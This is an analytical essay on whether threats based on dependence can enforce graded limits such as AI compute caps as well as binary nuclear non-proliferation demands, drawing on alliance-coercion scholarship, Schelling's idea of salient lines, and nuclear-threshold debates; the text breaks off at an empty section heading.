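# Binary and graded targets of leverage in nuclear and AI restraint

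## How dependence gives a state leverage

When a state relies on another for its defence, money or technology, its supplier can pressure it. Since the early 1960s the United States has threatened to withdraw troops, aid or supplies from several of its partners to keep them from building nuclear weapons. Writers on the subject usually describe this demand as all-or-nothing, since a partner either builds a bomb or does not, and others would notice if it did. Limits on artificial intelligence would instead set a maximum, such as on the computing power a developer uses or on how capable a system becomes, and a state could slightly exceed it without anyone noticing. The question is whether threats based on dependence lose their force when compliance is a matter of degree.

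### Threat and assurance

Coercion is the use of threats to change what someone else does. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, breaks it into three parts: a looming punishment, a demand, and an assurance that the target will not be punished if it complies. A target that expects punishment either way has no reason to comply, but the assurance is easy to overlook because people rarely say it aloud. Pauly takes the point from the economist Thomas Schelling, for whom "stop or I'll shoot" implied a promise not to shoot a person who stops.

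That promise is hard to make believable, and a bigger threat can make it harder. Pauly calls this the assurance dilemma: the steps a coercer takes to prove that it is serious also suggest that it may punish the target whatever the target does. South Africa's leaders in the 1980s expected sanctions over apartheid to continue whatever they did about their nuclear programme, so on Pauly's reading the nuclear pressure gave them little reason to yield. Saddam Hussein told his advisers in the 1990s that Iraq would be under sanctions with or without weapons inspectors. Targets also worry that a concession will expose past misconduct and lead to new demands. A coercer's strength does not solve these problems. The counts that Pauly collects put the success rate of US threats at 18, 29 or 31 percent, depending on the method.

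Pauly's four cases (South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran) are all states without a US alliance. Assurances matter more between a patron, which supplies protection, aid or technology, and a client, which depends on it. Pauly distinguishes a coercer's assurance, "I will not punish you if you comply", from an ally's, "I will defend you". A patron that threatens to withdraw its protection has to give both assurances at once, because the punishment is the end of the defence. The client must believe that the patron would end its protection if defied and continue it if obeyed.

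The threat is serious because the dependent state has no substitute for what it would lose. Blankenship (2020), in a presentation on how the United States gets its allies to spend more on defence, traces a patron's leverage to the credibility of its threat of abandonment and to the ally's dependence on its protection. *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (Snyder, 1984) describes a dilemma between this fear of abandonment and the fear of entrapment, or being dragged into a partner's war. Military spending, the subject of Blankenship's presentation, is a matter of degree, so the idea of dependence is not limited to all-or-nothing demands.

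A little arithmetic shows how the parts fit together. Let V be what the client gains by defying the patron and L what it loses if the patron withdraws. Let p be the chance of withdrawal after defiance, and q the chance of withdrawal even after compliance. The client does better by complying when

(p − q) × L > V

L represents the client's dependence, p is the credibility of the threat, and a good assurance keeps q close to zero. Suppose L is 100 and V is 40. With p at 60 percent and q at 10 percent, the left side is 50 and the client complies. If the patron blusters so much that the client now puts q at 30 percent, the left side falls to 30 and the client defies, even though it finds the threat as credible as before.

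### Gerzhoy's theory of alliance coercion

In *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015), the political scientist Gene Gerzhoy argued that a patron's guarantee of protection may not be enough to keep a client from seeking nuclear weapons, and that the patron may also have to threaten to leave. He was disputing the conventional view that a protected client feels safe and so has no need of a bomb.

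Nicholas Miller, another political scientist, lays out the steps of the argument in *Article Review 50* (2016). A client in a dangerous neighbourhood can never be fully confident that its patron will still defend it years from now, so it wants nuclear weapons as a hedge, even while the guarantee holds. To stop it, the patron threatens to abandon the client militarily, and promises to maintain or even increase its protection if the client gives up the programme. Whether the client gives way depends on how much it relies on the patron militarily.

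Gerzhoy tested this on the case of West Germany. In the late 1950s West Germany negotiated with France and Italy over producing nuclear weapons jointly, and in the early 1960s it secretly discussed paying for French uranium enrichment. Gerzhoy writes in Good Authority, a political science site for general readers, that President Kennedy threatened to withdraw US forces rapidly if the West Germans tried to acquire the bomb. In 1963 they disavowed nuclear cooperation with France and signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty. When they later balked at renouncing nuclear weapons permanently, the Johnson administration pressed them again. In 1968 National Security Adviser Walt Rostow warned a visiting parliamentary leader that a German bomb would "tear apart the alliance" and that the country might well not survive the period that followed. The United States combined these threats with promises. US troops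 stayed, and West Germany joined NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, where allies without nuclear weapons could discuss nuclear policy. West Germany signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in November 1969.

Few clients depend on a patron as heavily as West Germany did. In the same article, Gerzhoy applied the theory to Saudi Arabia, which does not rely on US troops or nuclear weapons to hold its territory and can buy arms elsewhere. He still thought the United States had leverage, because Saudi forces run on US equipment, which needs US spare parts and technicians and does not necessarily work with hardware from other countries. A cut-off could cripple those forces. This dependence comes from the cost of switching suppliers, and it is more like reliance on imported computer chips than West Germany's reliance on US troops.

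In support, Gerzhoy counts 27 US clients during the Cold War, 12 of which explored or pursued nuclear weapons. They included South Korea, Taiwan, France, the United Kingdom and West Germany, all of which, Miller notes, hosted large contingents of US troops and US nuclear weapons. The count is good evidence that protection alone does not remove the wish for a bomb, but it is no evidence that threats do, and France and the United Kingdom went on to build arsenals.

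### Doubts about the theory

Miller admired the article but objected that Gerzhoy is vague about what counts as a sufficient assurance, such as how many troops or what kind of consultation it requires. For West Germany, a sufficient assurance seems to have included a share in nuclear weapons themselves. When the Johnson administration dropped the Multilateral Force, a planned nuclear force that NATO members would crew together, the West Germans began to consider getting the bomb again. Korda (2018) argues more broadly that a patron that offers only guarantees or only threats is likely to push its client into hedging, that is, keeping the nuclear option open without taking it.

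Miller's other problem is why clients start weapons programmes at all, when they should foresee that their patrons will coerce them. Perhaps they hope to keep the programme secret, or want a bargaining chip. Miller himself suggests that the United States had no credible reputation for enforcement before the 1970s, so the West Germans may not have expected such harsh treatment.

This suggestion comes from his research on sanctions. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Miller found that since the late 1970s, when Congress wrote the threat of sanctions into law, sanctions had failed to halt weapons programmes already under way but had deterred states from starting new ones. This success is hard to see because sanctions are imposed only on states determined enough to go ahead despite the threat. Miller's doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014), adds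 that states dependent on the United States became less likely to pursue weapons once these policies were in place. It also allows that a credible threat can stop a running programme if the client is dependent and had underestimated the risk of sanctions. In the inequality above, such a client had estimated p too low and then corrected its estimate.

Alexander Lanoszka raises a more fundamental objection in *Atomic Assurance* (2018). If fear of abandonment drives a client towards the bomb, a threat of abandonment should drive it further. In the same terms, the threat raises p, but it also raises q, because the patron now looks unreliable, and V, because a state that may soon be alone has more use for a deterrent. The threat is also hard to carry out. Ending a treaty involves Congress and several parts of the US government, and about a decade passed between President Nixon's overtures to China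 and the end of the US alliance with Taiwan. Ending the alliance would also alarm other allies, and an adversary might see a chance to attack.

Lanoszka also reads the German record differently. By the time Rostow gave his warning in 1968, West German leaders had already decided against building their own bomb. Rainer Barzel, whom Rostow warned, apparently left the threat out of his memorandum to Chancellor Kurt Kiesinger, who never signed the NPT. Willy Brandt signed it soon after becoming chancellor in late 1969, to make his policy of reconciliation with Eastern Europe credible. The Nixon administration was standing back at that point, and one US document attributed the progress to an "absence of pressure".

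Lanoszka has the stronger argument about 1968 and 1969, because a threat that never reached the chancellor could hardly have influenced him. But Gerzhoy places Kennedy's threat to withdraw the troops before the concessions of 1963, and if West German leaders had ruled out a national bomb by 1968, that earlier pressure may be part of the reason. Lanoszka also accepts that alliance considerations led West Germany to sign the test ban, and that the alliance limited how long the government could resist the NPT.

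His account of the same years also describes a second dispute, over money, which is more directly relevant to demands that come in amounts. Keeping six divisions in West Germany cost the United States dollars and gold, and it wanted the West Germans to offset the cost by buying US weapons. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara linked the troops to the payments, telling his West German counterpart that he was making no threats but that the gold drain would be impossible to accept without the payments. The West Germans signed agreements and then fell behind on them. In the first year of the 1964 agreement they paid $267 million of a promised $1.14 billion, and over the next two years their government cut taxes and expanded welfare programmes. The 1967 settlement gave them easier terms and let the United States bring home 35,000 military personnel.

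The United States threatened West Germany with the same loss as in the nuclear dispute, but this demand could be met in part, and West Germany met it in part. The comparison is loose because the West German economy had slowed and the United States cared more about a German bomb than about late payments. These differences would have weakened the threat whether or not the demand was graded. Still, West Germany never had to refuse, because it could agree, pay something and plead a tight budget.

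Lanoszka thinks patrons rely on the wrong kind of dependence. Economic and technological dependence gives better leverage than military dependence, because a patron can cut trade, aid, credit or nuclear technology without telling the client that it will face its enemies alone. This worked better on South Korea, whose weapons programme was still primitive, than on West Germany, which was growing too rich to be pressured easily in this way. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, supports the technological half of the claim, arguing that a civil nuclear programme makes a would-be proliferator more vulnerable to sanctions, as well as easier to watch. But civil nuclear cooperation also spreads the knowledge a weapons programme needs, as Anderson et al. (2023) mention.

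### Enriched uranium and computing power

The most important nuclear knowledge is how to make the explosive material, and one way is to enrich uranium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and nearly all the rest is the heavier uranium-238. Centrifuges spin uranium as a gas to gradually separate the two. Most power reactors use fuel with 3 to 5 percent uranium-235. Uranium at 20 percent counts as highly enriched, and some research reactors use it. Iran has produced uranium at 60 percent, and weapons designers prefer about 90 percent. Most of the work of reaching 90 percent is done by the time uranium reaches 20 percent. If a sample of natural uranium has 1,000 atoms, 7 of them uranium-235, and only the heavier atoms are removed, 175 atoms remain at 4 percent, 35 at 20 percent, about 12 at 60 percent and about 8 at 90 percent.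 A state with a large stock at 20 percent therefore has nuclear latency, the ability to build a weapon soon without having built one. The other way to make the explosive material is to extract plutonium from spent reactor fuel. Lanoszka cites a 1970 estimate that West Germany, by then a signatory of the NPT, would within several years have reactors able to produce enough plutonium for 200 bombs a year.

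For AI the nearest counterpart is compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run their systems. In a training run, thousands of chips work for weeks or months to adjust a model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. Compute is measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb puts the total for a run at six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, that gives 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format common in training, and perhaps 40 percent of that in practice. At the lower rate, 10,000 H100s would need about 104 days for the run, and 20,000 would need 52. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often count them in H100-equivalents,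 so that a chip twice as fast counts as two. Compute has no natural stopping point, since a developer can always add another day or another hundred chips.

Very few companies supply the hardware. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, and other American firms, including Google, Amazon and AMD, design most of the alternatives outside China. TSMC manufactures nearly all of these chips, and its most advanced plants are in Taiwan. It buys its most important machines from ASML in the Netherlands, the only company that makes the extreme ultraviolet equipment for printing the finest circuits. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make the fast memory that sits beside the processor. In China, Huawei designs chips and SMIC manufactures them, but they are less advanced than the best. Most other states have no comparable source, so their dependence is technological,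 the kind Lanoszka considers most useful to a patron. The United States already exploits this dependence through export controls. Unlike the divisions it had in West Germany, however, the supply chain does not belong entirely to the United States, and a complete cut-off would require Taiwanese, Dutch and South Korean firms to cooperate.

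## What makes a target binary or graded

Uranium enrichment, like computing power, is continuous, since a centrifuge plant can stop at 19 percent or at 21. Yet writers usually treat the nuclear demand as a binary target, which a client either meets or fails to meet, and a limit on AI as a graded one, which a client can exceed by a little or a lot. This contrast combines four properties, and a demand can have some without the others.

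### Four separate properties

Every demand regulates some quantity, which may change in steps or continuously. Warheads come in whole numbers, while enrichment, explosive yield and training compute can take almost any value, so limits on them can be breached by arbitrarily small amounts.

The strategic value of the quantity may also change in steps or continuously, and it need not change in the same way as the quantity. A state can accumulate highly enriched uranium gram by gram, but a few hundred grams will not make a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check civil nuclear programmes, treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as roughly the amount at which a bomb becomes possible. Near that point the value of the stock rises steeply, although the stock grows gradually. Aircraft carriers are the opposite case, because a navy acquires them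 one at a time, but an eleventh makes it only somewhat stronger.

Salience is a property of the line that someone draws on the quantity. A line is salient if both sides recognise it as different in kind from the points around it. A national border is salient, but a line three kilometres inside it is not, though the ground may look the same at both.

Observability is whether the patron can detect a breach, which depends on instruments, access and the size of the breach. A client could cross even a salient line in a basement without anyone else knowing.

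In the earlier inequality, (p − q) × L > V, the way value rises with the quantity determines V, the gain from a breach of a given size. Observability and salience both affect p, the chance of withdrawal, because the patron has to notice the breach and then decide that it deserves the penalty. If q is close to zero, p is roughly d × r, where d is the chance that the patron notices a breach and r is the chance that it punishes one it has noticed. A patron that notices 90 percent of breaches but punishes only 20 percent of those gives a p of 18 percent, and so does a patron that notices 20 percent and punishes 90 percent of those. Better inspection would help the second patron much more than the first, which needs a line it is willing to enforce.

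### Horowitz and Kahn on strategic value

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who study military technology, argue that the strategic value of a nuclear weapon is binary while that of AI is continuous. Their commentary for the website AI Frontiers, *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), names two other differences: AI has far more uses, and it has no input as easy to withhold as plutonium or enriched uranium. A state either has the bomb or does not, they argue, and even the oldest and crudest bomb transforms its position in international politics. They cite the Israeli and US strikes of June 2025 on Iran's nuclear sites at Natanz and Fordow as evidence of how much the first bomb matters. An old machine gun or aircraft carrier does not transform a state's position in this way. In their view, AI resembles the machine gun because its usefulness depends more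 on how well it performs than on whether a state has it.

Horowitz and Kahn allow one exception. AI would also have a binary effect if superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work, gave its creator a lasting lead. They give this possibility little weight because they consider superintelligence an ambiguous and unproven concept, and they point out that advanced AI has strategic value well before anyone reaches it.

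*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) builds on the possibility that Horowitz and Kahn set aside. It uses game theory to model a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most of what people can. In the model, the state that first reaches AGI and keeps it under control dominates its rival completely, leaving it with almost nothing. The paper compares this race with a nuclear standoff, in which the rival can strike back, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. In the AGI race, the expected damage from a disaster does not affect the point at which the leader goes ahead. The model assumes that controlled AGI brings a step in value at least as steep as the one Horowitz and Kahn attribute to the bomb, and the mathematics cannot show that this assumption is true.

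The two technologies may also differ in whether the advantages keep growing after the first gain. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) says that AI's advantages do not plateau, and lists this among the features peculiar to AI. A state that can already destroy its enemy gets little from another hundred warheads. If AI has no such ceiling, a client that has gone slightly over a limit still has a reason to go further.

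Horowitz and Kahn are persuasive about the first bomb, but their Iranian example also counts against a purely binary view. Iran had no nuclear weapon in June 2025, yet Israel and the United States bombed plants that were bringing it closer to one. They evidently thought that the degree of closeness mattered. In *A Redline for Iran?*, Brewer and Miller (2021) estimated that Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, was probably as little as a month. A state one month from a bomb's worth of uranium has more bargaining power than a state ten years away, even if neither ever builds the weapon. The value of a nuclear programme probably rises gradually, then jumps near the end.

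A continuous quantity can still have an enforceable limit. Alcohol impairs drivers by degrees, but the law sets a blood alcohol limit that police can test for. Whether a limit on AI could work this way depends on the other properties, especially salience.

### Schelling on lines that hold

Thomas Schelling gave the classic account of salience in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960). He asked what limits two enemies could observe in a war if they could not negotiate openly, and concluded that such limits have to be qualitative and discrete. On a continuous scale, no bomb size or distance is a much more plausible limit than the ones next to it, so neither side can be confident that the other has the same limit in mind.

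Schelling illustrated this with a game. Several people, without consulting one another, each write down a limit on the use of nuclear weapons. The limit can cover the size of the weapons, the targets, the circumstances or anything else, and the players win a prize only if they all write the same thing. Schelling predicted that people who chose a simple and obvious limit would match others, while those who chose anything more elaborate would match few or none. He claimed only that the game gave a definite meaning to the idea that some limits stand out, not that it proved which limits would survive a war.

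Schelling says that discrete limits are better only partly because violations are easier to detect. Crossing a salient line is also a dramatic act, and both sides know that if they abandon this limit they may not find another. A bargainer who has held out for 50 percent is unlikely to settle at 47, because the small concession looks like the beginning of a collapse. A patron could therefore know everything about a breach and still lack a line that makes it seem important.

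A line can also be salient without a physical discontinuity behind it. In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling (2005) recalled that by about 1960 the smallest nuclear weapons could be less powerful than the largest conventional bombs. Some military planners thought the taboo on nuclear use should not cover these small weapons, but it did, simply because people believed nuclear weapons were different and expected others to believe it too. Schelling found similar conventions elsewhere in war. He thought that sending a single company of American infantry would look like greater participation than sending $5 billion worth of fuel, ammunition and spare parts. During the Korean War, Chinese aircraft from Manchuria touched their wheels down on North Korean airstrips before going on to bomb American targets, because the unwritten rules required their raids to start from North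 Korea.

People can also weaken such a convention. In 1953, President Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, told the National Security Council that the United States should break down the "false distinction" between atomic and other weapons. Later, opponents of the neutron bomb, a small weapon that kills mainly by radiation, feared that its modest blast would tempt commanders to use it and so blur the line between nuclear and conventional weapons. A line can also blur without anyone intending it. Schelling observed in *The Art of Commitment* that the Soviet bloc had once been almost a single territory that could be enclosed by one curve on a globe. Once Cuba joined, membership became a matter of degree, which raised doubts about which members Moscow would defend.

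This theory only partly fits patrons and clients. The enemies Schelling described bargained mostly through their actions, whereas a patron and its client can negotiate for years and write down any figure they like. Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966) concedes that, with enough time and legal resources, negotiators could have put a dividing line almost anywhere across Korea. Even an arbitrary line such as a parallel of latitude can serve if it is on everyone's map. A written agreement can thus give a number some of the authority a border already has. It is less useful for deciding later whether a small excess is worth a rupture, since both governments know the number could easily have been slightly higher.

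### Four weaknesses in a red line

The political scientists Dan Altman and Nicholas Miller applied Schelling's ideas to nuclear red lines, the stated limits beyond which one state threatens another with sanctions or force. They describe four weaknesses that a state seeking nuclear weapons can exploit. A red line is arbitrary if little distinguishes it from nearby points, so the state can go slightly past it and claim that nothing important has changed. It is imprecise if the two sides can reasonably disagree about whether an act crosses it. It is unverifiable if the state that drew it cannot tell whether it has been crossed. It is incomplete if the other state can get what it wants without crossing it. For example, a ban on extracting plutonium does not stop a state from building a bomb with enriched uranium.

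Altman and Miller treat all of these as matters of degree. They also separate precision from openness, since a government can announce a vague line publicly or leave a precise one unstated. They caution that a state that violates a weak red line might have violated a stronger one too, so the weakness is not necessarily the cause.

A demand is arbitrary if it lacks salience and unverifiable if it lacks observability. Imprecision comes from the wording, so it can affect any demand, binary or graded. A demand is incomplete when limiting the regulated quantity doesn't reliably limit the thing of strategic value. A cap on one input, for example, is complete only if nobody can reach the dangerous result with less of that input or with a substitute.

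Writers on AI have arrived at a similar list. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that the United States and China deter each other's most destabilising AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, examined this proposal in *Refining MAIM* (2025). It requires a red line that a state cannot avoid crossing if it commits the unwanted act, that the other side can monitor, and that governments can communicate clearly. These conditions correspond to completeness, verifiability and precision. The list omits salience, although MIRI does discuss salami tactics, or advancing by steps too small to provoke a response. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) sets similar requirements and suggests that training a model with some advanced level of hacking ability could be a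 red line. Which AI activities could serve as red lines, and how states could monitor one another, are left as open research questions.

### Five demands compared

The table applies the four properties to five demands, three nuclear and two on AI. The last column covers precision separately, because a line can be precise without being salient. The entries are judgements, and several depend on how much access inspectors have.

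| Demand | Does the quantity move in steps? | Does its strategic value? | Is the line salient? | Can others observe a breach? | Is the line precise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No nuclear test | No, yield is continuous | Partly, since a test proves that a design works | Yes | Usually, except at very low yields | Mostly |
| No assembled weapon | Yes | Largely, but closeness to a weapon also counts | Yes | With difficulty | No, parts are a problem |
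| No enrichment above 5 percent | No | No | Weakly, through custom | Yes at inspected plants, poorly at secret ones | Yes |
| No training run above a set FLOP total | No | Probably not | No | Only with access to chips or records | Yes, once rules define a run |
| No superintelligence | Probably not | Possibly | Yes, as an idea | With difficulty | No |

No row of the table has the same answer in every column. A ban on tests comes closest to a binary target, yet explosive yield is continuous, and states have tried to limit it by degree. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* recounts that the treaty was still held up in the US Senate during the Reagan administration amid arguments over Soviet cheating. A complete ban avoids disputes about whether an explosion was 140 kilotons or 160, but very small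 explosions are hard to detect at all.

Governments are still working on that problem. On 30 September 2026 the US National Nuclear Security Administration set off chemical explosives underground to improve its ability to detect low-yield nuclear blasts (The Straits Times, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast*, 2026). The explosion, in a tunnel, imitated a "decoupled" test, in which the tester sets off a device inside a large cavity to muffle the shock to the surrounding rock. China allegedly conducts such tests in secret (Trevithick, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, 2026). A test ban also cannot stop a state from building a simple bomb without testing it. The United States had never tested the bomb design it used on Hiroshima.

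The ban on assembled weapons has a clear step in quantity and a large step in value, but a breach is hard to see. Brewer and Miller estimated in 2021 that once Iran had enough uranium, it would still need a year or two to make a weapon that a missile could carry, and that this work would be much harder to detect than enrichment because inspectors do not track it. So the patron may be able to see enrichment, which is graded, better than weapon assembly, which is binary. The wording of the ban is also a problem, because a government that keeps the core of a bomb in one building and the explosives in another can say that it has no weapon. Hymans and Gratias describe how, faced with this difficulty over Iran, some Western leaders drew the line at a weapon and others at the capability to build one.

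The ceiling of 5 percent has the opposite strengths. A laboratory can determine whether a sample is at 4.9 or 5.1 percent, but nothing physical changes between the two. The ceiling stands out only by custom, because fuel for most power reactors falls just below it and a state with ordinary reactors has little need to go higher. It also leaves much of the danger in place. In the earlier example of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, enrichment to 5 percent removes 860 of the heavier atoms, and enrichment to 90 percent removes only about 132 more. A client could therefore comply while building a large stock that it could later enrich quickly. Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, criticises the United States and its allies for preferring tangible indicators of this kind when they draw red lines for suspect nuclear programmes.

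Klyman and Piliero draw harder lines here than those in the table. They argue that enriching uranium to bomb grade and extracting plutonium have no peaceful purpose, so the civil and military uses of nuclear technology are clearly separate, whereas an AI system that helps a chemist design drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. They are right about AI, but they overstate the separation in nuclear technology. Some research reactors have used highly enriched uranium, and France extracts plutonium from spent fuel to make new fuel for its power reactors. The nuclear lines are still clearer than any yet available for AI, partly because governments have spent decades defining and defending them.

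A drafter can sometimes avoid an arbitrary number by choosing zero. Schelling contrasted "no gas", which needs no explanation, with "some gas", which raises questions about how much, where and against whom. Zero works in the same way for nuclear tests, and it can work for enrichment because a state can have nuclear power without enriching its own uranium. The United Arab Emirates, for instance, gave up enrichment in its 2009 nuclear agreement with the United States and buys its reactor fuel abroad. AI, however, requires computing power, and since AI is useful in most of the economy, few governments would accept a compute limit of zero. The limit therefore has to fall in the middle of the scale, where no point stands out.

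A cap on training compute is therefore arbitrary even when it is exact. If the cap is 10²⁶ FLOP and a developer runs 10,000 H100s at the rate assumed earlier, each extra day adds about 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or roughly a third of one percent of the cap. A developer that runs a week over exceeds the cap by less than 3 percent, and the resulting model will probably be hard to distinguish from one trained within the cap. The cap is also incomplete, because better algorithms can improve performance without more compute, as Horowitz and Kahn note, and developers can extend a model's abilities considerably after the main training run, as MIRI adds. MIRI would rather draw the line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in data centres. Outsiders can observe more at those stages, but a limit on the number of chips in a building would be no less arbitrary than a limit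 on FLOP.

A ban on superintelligence would be salient, because the word names a difference in kind and people can rally to it. The ban might also mark a real jump in strategic value, if the exception Horowitz and Kahn allow is correct. But it would be hard to tell when someone had crossed the line. MIRI expects the speed-up AI gives AI researchers to grow smoothly, so there would be no obvious day on which a state broke the ban. Developers cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be even at a narrow task such as finding software flaws, and a foreign government would know less than they do.

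Hendrycks has suggested drawing a more definite line at the use of thousands of AI systems for fully automated AI research. MIRI objects that a state that waited for this would be reacting at the last possible moment. Drawing the line earlier and in more measurable terms creates a different problem. A participant in the interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) pointed out that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the danger that prompted it. The enrichment ceiling has the same fault, but physicists can at least calculate how far 5 percent enrichment is from a bomb, while nobody can yet calculate how far a given number of FLOP is from superintelligence.

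## Whether the bomb was a binary target

Accounts of nuclear restraint usually assume that a client either had a bomb or did not, and that other governments could tell which. Both assumptions are close to true on the day of a nuclear test, but they become less accurate the earlier one looks in a weapons programme, back towards the plants that make the explosive material.

### The case for the nuclear test

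The political scientist Jacques Hymans makes the best case for a sharp line in *When Does a State Become a “Nuclear Weapon State”?* (2010). He accepts that a weapons programme advances through many stages. But he argues that acquiring even a small arsenal is a revolutionary act in international politics, so one stage has to count as the threshold. Traditionally that has been the first nuclear test, and he thinks it should remain so.

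A nuclear test is sudden and public, as is the change in status it marks. Governments have little room to dispute it, because an explosion of several kilotons is hard to explain away. The NPT also uses testing as a threshold, recognising as nuclear-weapon states only those that had made and exploded a device before 1 January 1967. A state that wants its bomb to deter others has a further reason to test, since they must know about the weapon to be deterred by it. Hymans counts ten states that had become nuclear powers by 2010, and at least seven of them tested before they added weapons to their arsenals.

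Outsiders are also good at detecting tests. Their instruments picked up North Korea's first test in 2006, although its yield was at most about 1 kiloton. Hymans concludes that nobody can now test in secret, which is slightly too strong, since the US government was still working in 2026 on how to detect muffled explosions. But a state with an unproven design wants a large explosion, which is much harder to hide.

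It is less certain what a test proves. People can agree that an explosion took place and still disagree for years about whether the state has become a nuclear power. India exploded a device in 1974 and called it peaceful. The yield was disappointing, perhaps 2 to 4 kilotons, and as Lebovic notes, other governments reacted far more mildly than they did to India's openly military tests in 1998. According to *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (Levite and Dalton 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study, India probably did not start producing weapons, or even a stock of their components, until the 1980s or early 1990s. Even after the 1998 tests, it needed at least another year before it had a usable force. North Korea's 2006 explosion was so weak that Hymans took it as evidence that the country did not yet have a working bomb. Later tests, including one of well over 100 kilotons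 in 2017, removed that doubt.

### Arsenals without tests

Israel has probably had usable nuclear weapons since 1973, and perhaps since 1967. It has apparently never tested one and does not officially admit to having any. It promised the United States that it would not be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East. In November 1968, while Israel was negotiating to buy American F-4 fighter jets, the Pentagon official Paul Warnke asked the Israeli ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, what the word meant. Rabin said that a device would not count if Israel had neither tested nor announced it. The following year President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached a private understanding, and Washington stopped pressing Israel as long as it kept its weapons untested and undeclared.

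In 1977, before South Africa had produced any highly enriched uranium, the Soviet Union and the United States discovered that it was preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert. Both pressed it to stop. South Africa gave way and did not use the site, but it then secretly built a handful of nuclear weapons. Some analysts suspect that it tested one over the South Atlantic in 1979, but the evidence has never been conclusive. Pakistan reportedly began making weapons by the early 1990s but kept the explosive cores, the warheads and the delivery vehicles in separate places, and it did not test until 1998.

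Bell and colleagues, writing in *The Washington Quarterly* in 2023, list the deals that kept these three arsenals hidden among the successes of US policy. Since all three states still had the bomb, the deals can only count as successes, and then only partial ones, if the United States had goals besides preventing the bomb, such as avoiding open tests, declarations and reactions from neighbours.

Scholars disagree about how much these exceptions count. In the early 1990s Avner Cohen and Benjamin Frankel argued that Israel was the first of a new generation of states that would build bombs quietly. Hymans replies that no such generation appeared. India, Pakistan and North Korea all eventually tested, South Africa gave up its weapons, and Cohen himself later called Israel a unique case. US intelligence also learned of the Israeli and Pakistani weapons soon after they existed. Mian (2016) is less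 convinced and cites the Hiroshima bomb, which was untested. Hymans answers that the United States had tested a different design in New Mexico three weeks earlier, and that without this test American leaders would not have been sure they had a bomb.

Hymans is right about what most states have done, but a patron has to consider what its own clients will do once it starts punishing tests. If it punishes a test but not a quiet arsenal, a client that wants a bomb has a good reason not to test. South Africa's behaviour after 1977 and Israel's after 1969 fit this pattern. A test is therefore least reliable as a sign of who has the bomb when a patron has made testing the red line.

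### Significant quantities

Analysts who feared a surprise of this kind began to draw the line earlier, at the explosive material. The IAEA defines a significant quantity, or a bomb's worth, as 8 kilograms of plutonium or the 25 kilograms of uranium-235 already mentioned. The agency intended these figures as a guide for inspections, but many officials came to treat a state with one significant quantity as if it had a weapon. When a journalist asked Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, in 2004 whether North Korea had made its plutonium into weapons or only had the material, he replied, "What's the difference?" The strategist Albert Wohlstetter had argued in 1979 that a government that can assemble a bomb in days can threaten its neighbours just as well as one that already has it.

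Hymans uses North Korea to illustrate the difference. In November 1993 US intelligence judged it more likely than not that the country already had one or two weapons. By 2002 the CIA was telling Congress, without the earlier caution, that North Korea had had one and possibly two since the early 1990s. In 2008 North Korea handed over about 18,000 pages of operating records, which reportedly indicated that it had removed no plutonium from its reactor before 1992. If the records are right, neither the weapons that Washington had worried about for more than a decade nor the material for them existed. Once North Korea did have plutonium, its first nuclear test largely failed. Hymans argues that outsiders have difficulty telling whether a state has a significant quantity and easily underestimate the work that remains once it does. He has also written that recent weapons projects contradict the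 common belief that almost any state could now build a bomb.

Hymans also worries about incentives. Japan has far more than a significant quantity of plutonium but no bomb. If other governments treated the material as equivalent to a weapon, Japan's leaders could find themselves in charge of a nuclear power without having decided to create one. Weak states might also try to claim nuclear status with a little smuggled uranium. Hymans thinks leaders hold back partly because going nuclear feels like a momentous choice, and that drawing the line earlier would make it feel less momentous.

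Hymans's critique shows that a significant quantity of fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction, is poor evidence that a state has weapons. Patrons still have a reason to draw their red lines before a test, even though earlier lines are less clear. A good measure of nuclear status should change when the status changes, but a red line has to come early enough for the threat behind it to work. Once a client has tested successfully, the threat of abandonment has failed, and carrying it out would leave the patron facing a nuclear-armed state that needs its support less. Hymans accepts that controls on fissile material may help to prevent proliferation.

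### "No weapon" and "no weapons capability"

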